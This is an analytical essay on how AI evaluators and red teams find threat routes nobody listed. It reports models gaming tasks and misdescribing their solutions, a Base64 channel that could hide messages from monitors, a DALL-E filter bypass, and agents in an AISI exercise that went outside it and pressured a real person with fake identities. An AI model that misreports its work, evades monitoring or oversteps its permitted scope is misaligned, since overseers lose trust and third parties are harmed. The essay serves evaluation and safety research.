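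Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions inaccurately. The numbers in its explanations differed slightly from those in its code, which concealed what the code was doing. At first peralice believed the explanations and thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged the model for cheating. Reviewers therefore have to check a model's explanation against what it did.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

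When models cheat less, their scores are easier to interpret, but evaluators see fewer unintended solutions to learn from. A model that avoids shortcuts during a test may still be able to find them when an attacker asks it to.

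## Can open-ended red-teaming find the routes that threat models leave out?

Evaluators sometimes discover an unlisted route when a model surprises them during a planned test. They can also search for one through *open-ended red-teaming*, in which testers attack or explore a system without a fixed list of attacks or harms, hoping to find what nobody predicted. The search takes money and skilled people, so a developer has to decide whether it is worth doing. Researchers disagree about how seriously developers should take a danger that nobody can yet describe.

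### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The best-known argument for worrying about routes that nobody has described comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* names the argument after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about a superhuman mind, saying that nobody could write one.

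If you could predict every move Deep Blue makes, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all its moves, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. To show how these two beliefs fit together, the entry uses a hypothetical second player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your move forecasts for the two players are identical on every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

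If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that you missed, and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue improves them. An evaluator who estimates an AI system's chance of taking each step on a list is likewise forecasting moves, and could do that well while misjudging the outcome.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to handle. The Go program that lost to amateurs and beat KataGo fits this description. In a harder case from the same entry, people in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution because they lacked the physics. A specialist could likewise see a workable route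 and dismiss it.

Yudkowsky accepts that this uncertainty has limits. Even a far more intelligent opponent cannot beat a person who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses. Similarly, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do in a game, but knows that it will not knock the board over (Yudkowsky, 2015). A related entry, *Strong uncontainability*, concludes that no agent can be beyond our understanding in every domain.

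The stronger player can also lose if it starts far enough behind. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal played the chess program Stockfish after removing its queen. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points and Stockfish with 30. The blogger planned to trade pieces at every opportunity, because trading all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points against 18 and increase the advantage from 30 to 50 per cent. Stockfish set traps and won some pieces, but titotal won the game. To predict the result, you would have needed to know the size of the head start as well as who played better.

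The argument can also justify almost any level of alarm. We are confident in Deep Blue because it had a record of winning, whereas a new AI system facing an unfamiliar kind of target has no such record. Almost any capable system might have a route that nobody has foreseen, and because this is equally true of dangerous and harmless systems, it doesn't change the odds that a particular system is dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent can both cite the argument, and it gives neither a reason to change their estimate. A Lawfare review makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that it does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

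The argument does support the more modest conclusion that evaluators should not treat a list of routes as complete just because they can't think of another one. That is a reason to search for more, though it doesn't show what a search would find.

### Asking for a described route first

Many developers want a concrete threat model before they act. For example, Cohere, an AI company that sells to businesses, focused its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) on risks that are known, measurable or observable today. It set aside risks such as autonomy and nuclear weapons partly because research on them was "often lacking clear theoretical threat models".

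Cohere reasonably objected that studies of AI and biological weapons looked only at access to information, ignored the other steps an attack would require, and did not compare AI with the internet. The 153-person laboratory trial later made that comparison, but it could only test a route that people had already described.

Cohere's rule for releasing a model shows the drawback of this approach. Cohere considers a new model safe and secure enough to launch if tests find no significant regression from the versions it has already launched. A dangerous ability, however large, would not appear as a regression if none of the tests measured it.

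Industry guidance also starts from described routes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) argues for covering only selected kinds of risk because safety policies are most useful where a model adds danger beyond existing tools and the harm could be severe. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to set out "the sequence of steps that a threat actor must take". Some steps are necessary, but those drawn from past attacks may only be the ones attackers have usually taken.

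Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, wants red teams to use realistic threat models too. It mainly objects to tests for abstract social biases, which it thinks draw attention away from fraud, data leaks and other concrete harms. It also wants testers to examine whole products in use, because a harmless language model can become hazardous once it can run code or make payments. Testing the whole product could reveal routes that a test of the model alone would miss. The risk of requiring realistic threat models is that people judge what is realistic by what they have seen. A plan to beat KataGo with a program that loses to amateurs would not have seemed realistic before anyone tried it.

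The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. They do not class the risk of nuclear war in the next decade as speculative, because more observations are unlikely to resolve it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to base them on.

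Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing now to limit the damage from developments that nobody expected. Their example is phishing. An attacker can have an AI system do a series of tasks that each look innocent, such as writing a persuasive email, so restrictions on the model are a poor defence. Email filters, browser protections and staff training don't depend on knowing how the attacker produced the message, so in effect they protect against many routes at once.

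In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is abnormal because its risks can emerge without even its developers knowing. They argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, especially when less restrictive measures might work. They note that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders adopted these tools without governments having to restrict them. They concede that such transitions were painful and that attackers briefly had a large advantage when computer worms first spread.

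The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to separating speculative risks from ordinary ones, because forecasters also disagree about ordinary risks such as nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The reply also warns against reasoning that enough uncertainty justifies acting as if a situation were safe. It compares this to the reasoning of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

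That comparison supports acting on an unproven danger that people can describe, but gives less support to acting on one that nobody can describe, because in March 2020 people could already describe how a contagious virus might spread around the world. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

Whether anyone has described a route is a poor test of whether a danger exists, because it depends on how many people have looked, how long they spent and what they thought to try. For example, two years of expert review missed the attack on HAWK that an AI system later found. It is still reasonable to demand a described route before restricting what people may do, because without one it is hard to tell whether a restriction would help.

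Neither side can easily persuade the other by argument. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to present strong evidence either way, so people fall back on what they already believed. A search can sometimes produce evidence that both sides accept, because nobody can dismiss a route as undescribed once testers have found it.

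### How OpenAI's external testers work

OpenAI has invited outside testers to examine its main models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company runs these exercises.

OpenAI first decides what it wants to learn and whom to invite. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. The testers may be scientists, lawyers, doctors, security specialists or people who know a region's politics, and OpenAI also considers their age, gender, location and languages. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, describes more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke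 45 languages. They tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June.

Threat models affect even open-ended red-teaming. OpenAI's staff usually set the initial priorities for testing, using threat modelling, early test results and past problems. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. Outside testers can then widen the search. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives them open-ended instructions. In more structured exercises, it specifies the areas and threat models in advance.

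The version of the model that testers use affects what they can find:

| What testers can use | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early version without safeguards | Emerging abilities, before safeguards hide them | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| A version with some safeguards | Abilities added by later training, and whether refusals work | How the finished product behaves |
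| A version with nearly all its safeguards | Weaknesses in the wider system | Weaknesses in monitoring and enforcement |
| The released product | How everything works together in normal use | Problems that users meet first |

A developer who wants to find unlisted routes would do better to test a fully trained version of a model that refuses very little than an early version. The early version won't refuse to answer, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that models without later training are harder to use and generally do not show everything they can do.

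The software testers use also affects what they try. A chat window encourages them to explore, a form for labelling outputs steers them towards set tasks, and an API lets them run many tests automatically. None of these guarantees enough computing power for a long attempt. A tester spending an afternoon in a chat window would be unlikely to discover that a model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which took at least 30 million tokens.

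Testers record each finding as a prompt and response or a whole conversation, and add a category, a severity rating and an explanation of the rating. OpenAI then checks whether its policies cover the behaviour. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers can therefore report problems that nobody had thought to prohibit.

### What open-ended testing has found

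The clearest surprise came from the GPT-4o exercise, in which the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Imitated voices can help with fraud, but here no one had asked for the imitation. OpenAI responded with safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices.

Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could convert text to and from coded forms such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters. Computers can easily reverse Base64, but the finding raised the question of whether one model could disguise a message that another could read. OpenAI developed further evaluations to find out. Of the published examples, this is the closest to a route missing from threat models, because the ability might let models exchange information that a human reader would not notice.

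Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 found that they could get past a filter by describing something that looked like a prohibited image without being one, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed weaknesses in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and self-harm.

These discoveries were useful, but most were unexpected behaviours or holes in a safeguard, and none was a complete new way to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI chose the examples, so they show that open-ended testing can find surprises but not how often it does. The published record could also leave out serious discoveries. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publicising a newly discovered technique may help people misuse it. If testers had found a serious new route to a biological or cyber attack, the developer would have good reason to keep it secret.

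OpenAI turns many red-team findings into tests it can repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, staff started with prompts from the human testers and used GPT-4 to write many similar ones. Another GPT-4 program then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Cohere's red team found that a model might stop following safety instructions when somebody reworded them. Cohere used the data to build a test for this problem, which it ran on later versions.

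Repeatable tests cost much less than another round of human testing and show whether an old problem has returned, but they are less likely to reveal a new one. A thousand variations on one prompt still test a single idea, and the versions of KataGo that trained against a known attack soon lost to variations on it. A developer that gradually replaced its open-ended testing with tests built from past findings would end up with another fixed list of known problems.

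### Letting AI models do the searching

AI models can also search for unexpected behavior in other models, which makes a much larger search practical. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag bad answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The researchers had decided in advance what kind of reply to look for, so the search covered many questions but only a narrow range of harms.

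Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to remove that restriction in *Automated Capability Discovery*. They had one model act as a scientist studying another model or a copy of itself. The scientist model invents a task and a way to score it, and the other model attempts the task. The scientist model then tries to generate a new task that is interestingly different, based on the earlier tasks and results. With models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, this method produced thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of broader abilities and weaknesses. People who checked the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

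This approach directly addresses a limitation of human-anchored evaluation, since no specialist has to choose the tasks. Some human influence remains because the scientist model learned from human writing, and the tasks it rates as interesting probably reflect what people have found interesting. When a model studies a copy of itself, both copies may also have the same blind spots. Most of the tasks are small and self-contained, so a long list of them does not show whether a model could combine several abilities into a route to serious harm.

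Anthropic released Petri, a free tool, in October 2025. An AI auditor holds long conversations with a model in simulated situations, and another model then scores the conversations. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report a fictional company for wrongdoing even when what it did was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri is mostly used to study what models tend to do, not the limits of what they can do. People also have to write the starting instructions, although the auditor decides how to follow them up.

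Developers are also applying automation to more complicated products. Scale AI reports that single-message tests do not predict how a model will behave over a long conversation, and that its researchers have used language models to automate longer attacks. It has also built tests for AI agents that use a web browser. It recommends having red teams try to complete a forbidden task without alerting the system that monitors them. The designers of such a test define success and leave the method open.

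The attack on KataGo remains the best demonstration of what an automated search can do, but that search could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. A search that relies on another AI model to judge its results will tend to find only what that model identifies as important.

### What Europe requires and companies promise

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to include open-ended testing in their evaluations of the most advanced models. Under Measure 3.2, this testing must aim to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Signing is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to about five to 15 companies.

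Under this measure, open-ended testing is meant to improve the company's understanding of risks it has already identified. An earlier part of the code has the company list the serious risks its model might pose and develop scenarios for each. Testers could well find an unlisted route to a listed harm, such as a new kind of cyberattack, but they are less likely to find a harm outside the company's categories. The code partly compensates by having companies consider incidents, monitoring after release and information from outside groups when they compile the list.

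Another provision, Measure 3.5, could help more, because outsiders who choose their own questions are less likely to repeat the assumptions behind the developer's tests. After release, companies must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not punish evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

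Companies promise much less in their safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Their organisation, SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored between zero and 10 per cent on finding unknown risks. A score of zero means the policy does not mention the subject, and 10 means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them.

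Stelling and colleagues also looked for commitments to use red-team findings to revise risk models, and again no company scored above 10 per cent. Without that step, a developer could fix the particular problem when testers discover a new route, but keep the same list of threats for its next model.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practice. For years OpenAI had used outside testers to look for new risks, but its policy scored no more than 10 per cent on this criterion. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it because the reviewers could not tell whether it had continued. They judged the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which did require the company to argue that no important threat model went untested. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Google and Meta have also revised their policies since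 the review, though Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still begins with named catastrophic outcomes in three areas and the scenarios that could lead to them.

A written promise still matters, because a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised to continue. But companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy. It is harder to show that a company searched well enough for something unknown than to show that it ran a particular test. A promise to spend a set amount of time on open-ended testing, with outside testers who can choose their own methods, would therefore be easier to check than a promise to identify all new risks.

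### Why finding nothing proves little

If a red team reports that it found no new routes, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the possible routes it covered. Nobody has a complete list of routes to compare with.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and sometimes solve it by catching fish twice. If two red teams search the same system separately, the equivalent estimate is

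N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the total. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the total should be about 30. Between them the teams have found 25, so only about five remain.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, but 70 of them involve methods that people with the teams' training would never try. Both teams would search only among the other 30, so they could report the same numbers and reach the same estimate of 30, missing 70 flaws. Adding more teams with the same training would make the teams more confident in the wrong estimate.

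Choosing testers from different professions and countries makes their blind spots less alike, but they may still share some that are common to humans. For example, the grandmasters who tried AlphaZero's puzzles missed most of its moves. An AI system that searches differently may therefore add more to a team than another human expert.

Testers also have to recognise a new route when a model proposes one. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to become harder, because testers will need more knowledge to judge the work of more capable models. A biologist who sees a model propose an odd approach may reasonably take it for a mistake, because most odd proposals are mistakes. In software, the tester can run the proposal on a private copy of the target and see whether it works. Nobody can safely do that with a suggested biological weapon, so an unfamiliar idea is more likely to go unrecognised in biology,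 where it might do the most harm.

The number of testers matters as well as the number of attempts. If one user in 100,000 would discover a dangerous route, about ten people in a population of a million users would find it. A team of 100 testers, each a hundred times as likely to find it as an ordinary user, would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

Red-teaming results also go out of date. A developer may change the model or connect it to new tools after the testers finish, and users invent new ways to work with it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, therefore relies on monitoring after release to detect unexpected misuse and hazardous capabilities. Monitoring covers far more users than any red team could include, but it may detect a dangerous route only after someone has started to use it.

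## How else can an evaluation allow for routes nobody has listed?

Besides using red teams to search for unlisted routes, evaluators can design tests, thresholds and safeguards that depend less on knowing the route in advance. Developers and government institutes have begun to do this.

### Scoring the result of a whole task

If evaluators score only the final result, a model gets credit for any route that reaches it. When researchers at Anthropic tested whether models could secretly sabotage a software project, they used large code bases, which offer many places to hide a fault. Duvenaud (2024) explains in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* that the team therefore did not have to guess which strategy a model would choose.

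Simulated networks apply the same approach to hacking, but their designers still decide which routes exist. Specialists build each of AISI's networks around a planned chain of weaknesses. A real company's network also contains mistakes that nobody planned, and a model cannot exploit those in a simulation that leaves them out.

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. An agent captured a machine by leaving a marker file on it, however it got in. But only 43 of the machines were on the designers' attack paths, and the other 113 were decoys. An agent that tried to break into a decoy would probably have found nothing to exploit.

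The researchers also had agents attack 15 real web applications with 110 listed flaws. Their software checked whether an attack worked, then whether it used a listed flaw. Agents also found real flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular AI image generator. These did not count toward the automatic score, so the researchers checked them by hand and reported them separately. Liu and colleagues warn that their scoring may miss "alternative valid attack paths". Even a test on real software can therefore score a model too low when it takes an unlisted route.

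Testing a real system avoids some of these problems. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own systems. One weakness they found took five separate steps to exploit. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

More realistic tests can also do more harm. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person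 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had not anticipated that agents would target real people. Liu and colleagues exclude social engineering and attacks through suppliers' software from their tests, so they could not have observed this behaviour. The attempts failed, so they show where the agent looked for a solution but not that it could have succeeded there. AISI adds that a mistake in some of the instructions made agents believe the exercise had no permitted solution, though some agents went outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it. AISI is now restricting internet access and checking that each task has a working intended solution. These precautions are sensible, but they will also close off some of the unlisted routes that evaluators would want to know about.

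Some routes exist only because of what other agents have done. One agent in AISI's exercise left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's earlier progress. Liu and colleagues reset their networks before every run, which makes the results comparable but removes such routes.

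Testing the whole task can also correct the opposite error, in which tests of separate steps overstate what a model can do. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to combine them. However, a low score on a whole task does not show why the model failed. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that AISI's tests cannot distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to plan a long attack. Giving the model hints can help to separate the two. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 where the flaws in the web applications were, its success rate rose from 16 to 33 per cent, so much of its difficulty had been in finding the flaws.

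### Letting the model find its own method

Evaluators can let a model practise and reward it for any method that succeeds, instead of training it on human demonstrations, which Josh Clymer warned can hide its best performance. The program that beat KataGo learned this way.

For this to work, evaluators need a safe copy of the target and an automatic way to recognise success. The model must also succeed occasionally, because until it does there is nothing to reward, and success is unlikely on a long task. If a route has ten steps and the model makes the right choice at each step one time in ten, it will complete the route about once in ten billion attempts.

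Evaluators could speed up the training by rewarding each correct step. If the model keeps its progress, it then needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in all. But evaluators can reward a step only if they already know it is correct, so the training would steer the model along a route somebody has listed.

Long attempts also use a lot of compute. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Ten thousand practice attempts of that length would use a trillion tokens. The training may also produce a more dangerous model than the developer planned to release, and the developer would then have to protect that model from theft.

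Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what likely attackers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include further training and better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It also notes that developers report giving models more computing power or several attempts. Google aims to use suitable scaffolds, more computing power and "other augmentations". Both the code and Google's policy allow trial-and-error training but don't require it.

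Supporting software is cheaper than a long period of training and can also make a large difference. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a model ranked 15th matched Mythos once the firm added supporting software. It makes sense to try such software before training, although the people who write it may build in their own way of working.

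### Leaving a safety margin

If evaluators suspect that they have underestimated a model, they can lower the score at which precautions begin. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for testing errors such as under-elicitation, changes in the model after the tests, and safeguards that fail. The code requires only that the margin's size be "appropriate", so companies choose the size and have to give details in their reports to the EU's AI Office.

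Recent safety policies don't give a number either. METR's sample policy suggests that developers could look at past cases of under-elicitation, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. Google keeps a "safety buffer" below its danger thresholds. If a model reaches the alert level but Google judges it still far from dangerous, Google may change that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold.

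Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a buffer of six times the "effective compute", meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and chose a buffer larger than that so that a model would not become dangerous between tests. It therefore based the buffer's size on the testing schedule, not on a record of how wrong past tests had been.

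Some past tests underestimated models by more than that. Better elicitation raised Google DeepMind's score on AI research about fivefold, the time horizon of the best models in AISI's cyber tests about sevenfold, and GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of vulnerability twentyfold. With a sevenfold margin, METR's eight-hour cyber tier would begin at about 70 minutes, a level that GPT-5 had already passed on METR's software tasks in 2025. These three tests are well-known failures, so they probably exaggerate the usual error, but nobody has a representative record to use instead.

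Evaluators can also work backwards from the harm. Duvenaud's team measured how models behaved in short interactions, simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of these interactions, and derived thresholds from the results. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster in a year with 100,000 independent opportunities for one. The chance of disaster at each opportunity must then be below about one in ten million. To show this directly with 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need about 30 million trials without a disaster.

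A margin also helps only if the evaluators' measure captures the danger. In the invented arcade game, the program passed the experts' hardest step only 10 per cent of the time but had an easier route to the goal. If the evaluators had set their danger level at 30 per cent on that step and then halved it to be safe, the program would still have been below the 15 per cent limit.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict whether there will be a gap between a warning sign and a dangerous ability, or how large it will be. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review those assumptions. They say development should stop if the assumptions do not hold up.

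The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July includes rules for regular risk reports and for external review.

### Acting on general ability

Developers can also take precautions once a model is powerful enough, even if no test has revealed a particular danger. European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the law passed, but the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code warned that hundreds might within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of ability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Even the 100 safety staff they wanted the EU to employ would struggle to examine hundreds of models closely.

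A threshold based on training computation can also miss dangerous models. Google's small security model found more flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine than the much more general Claude Opus 4.6. Models can improve after their main training, and AISI saw a large gain in hacking ability between two versions of Mythos Preview. METR's sample policy therefore has the developer run quick tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools.

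However, a trigger that only leads to more tests will not help if those tests cover the same list of routes. Google has this problem too, because it uses general benchmarks to decide whether an updated model needs a new assessment against its existing thresholds. To protect against an unlisted route, a general trigger has to lead directly to precautions.

METR's sample policy includes a trigger of this kind for models that might sabotage the company developing them. One sign that a model has met the trigger is an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Another is evidence that time horizons no longer predict what models can do by themselves. The company must then restrict what the model can access and monitor its reasoning, even if nobody has worked out how the model would commit sabotage.

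For biology, the sample policy has the company presume that a new model is dangerous if it matches the test scores of certain models whose developers took precautions. The presumption holds until better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. The 153-person trial was evidence of this kind, but its main result was too uncertain to settle whether even the models it tested were dangerous.

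### Watching what happens after release

Measure 3.5 of the European code requires companies to monitor their models after release. The suggested methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for reporting flaws, and watching public forums and known malware. Companies must also reassess their safety framework if a serious incident or near miss with their own model or a similar one suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable. One developer can therefore learn about a missing route from another's incident if someone reports it.

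AISI discovered what its agents were doing because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They could notice this without anyone having predicted that an agent would create fake identities. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI did not detect it until the 28th. AISI then stopped every run in about an hour. It now plans to monitor its evaluations as they happen.

A public service produces much more activity to watch. Suppose ten of ten million conversations are dangerous, and a monitor flags nine of them along with one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Staff would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find the nine dangerous conversations. The monitor may also be less likely to flag a dangerous conversation that follows an unfamiliar route.

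Developers cannot monitor or recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. The Decoder reports that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks, and about seven months behind on its simulated networks. If a developer discovers a new hacking route by monitoring a closed model, defenders may have only a few months before people can use the same route with a downloaded model.

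Monitoring works best against dangers that start small, such as a new kind of fraud. If the first use of a route could kill many people, the developer would learn about it too late.

### Guarding the steps that every route needs

A safeguard at a necessary step works against every route, including those nobody has thought of. In AISI's exercise, agents needed the internet connection to reach anyone outside. AISI is now building finer controls on such connections. These controls could block fake identities, malicious messages and methods that no agent has tried yet.

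The attempt to put malicious code into a public project also failed at a necessary step, because someone had to approve the code whatever approach the agent took. But approval was necessary only for that plan, and the agent also tried to persuade people to run malicious code directly. AISI warns that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being careful and not on a technical barrier.

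Anyone who wants to misuse a closed model has to steal it or use it through a service the developer can control. Both Google and METR's sample policy therefore call for protection against theft that matches the model's capabilities. METR's policy also requires identity checks for customers who want advanced help with hacking or biology. Neither safeguard works once the developer has published the model for download. The European code exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little.

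In biology, the most promising necessary steps involve physical materials. A safeguard at such a step can still rely on old patterns, as did the DNA-screening software that missed sequences AI had redesigned. It also has to cover every supplier. If 95 out of 100 suppliers check their customers, the checks will hardly hinder an attacker who can find out which five do not. Much of the resulting delay and paperwork falls on legitimate customers, and an AI developer usually cannot impose such checks by itself.

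| Remedy | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the result of a whole task | The setting contains the routes that matter | Designers decide which routes exist |
| Trial-and-error training | The model sometimes succeeds, and software can recognise success | There may be too many strategies to search |
| Safety margin | The danger shows up on the scale that evaluators use | Nobody knows how large the margin should be |
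| General triggers | Danger rises with computing or broad ability | False alarms, and small specialised models that stay below the threshold |
| Monitoring after release | Early incidents are small and noticeable | The harm may come first |
| Safeguards at necessary steps | No route can avoid the step | Few steps qualify, and developers do not control many of them |
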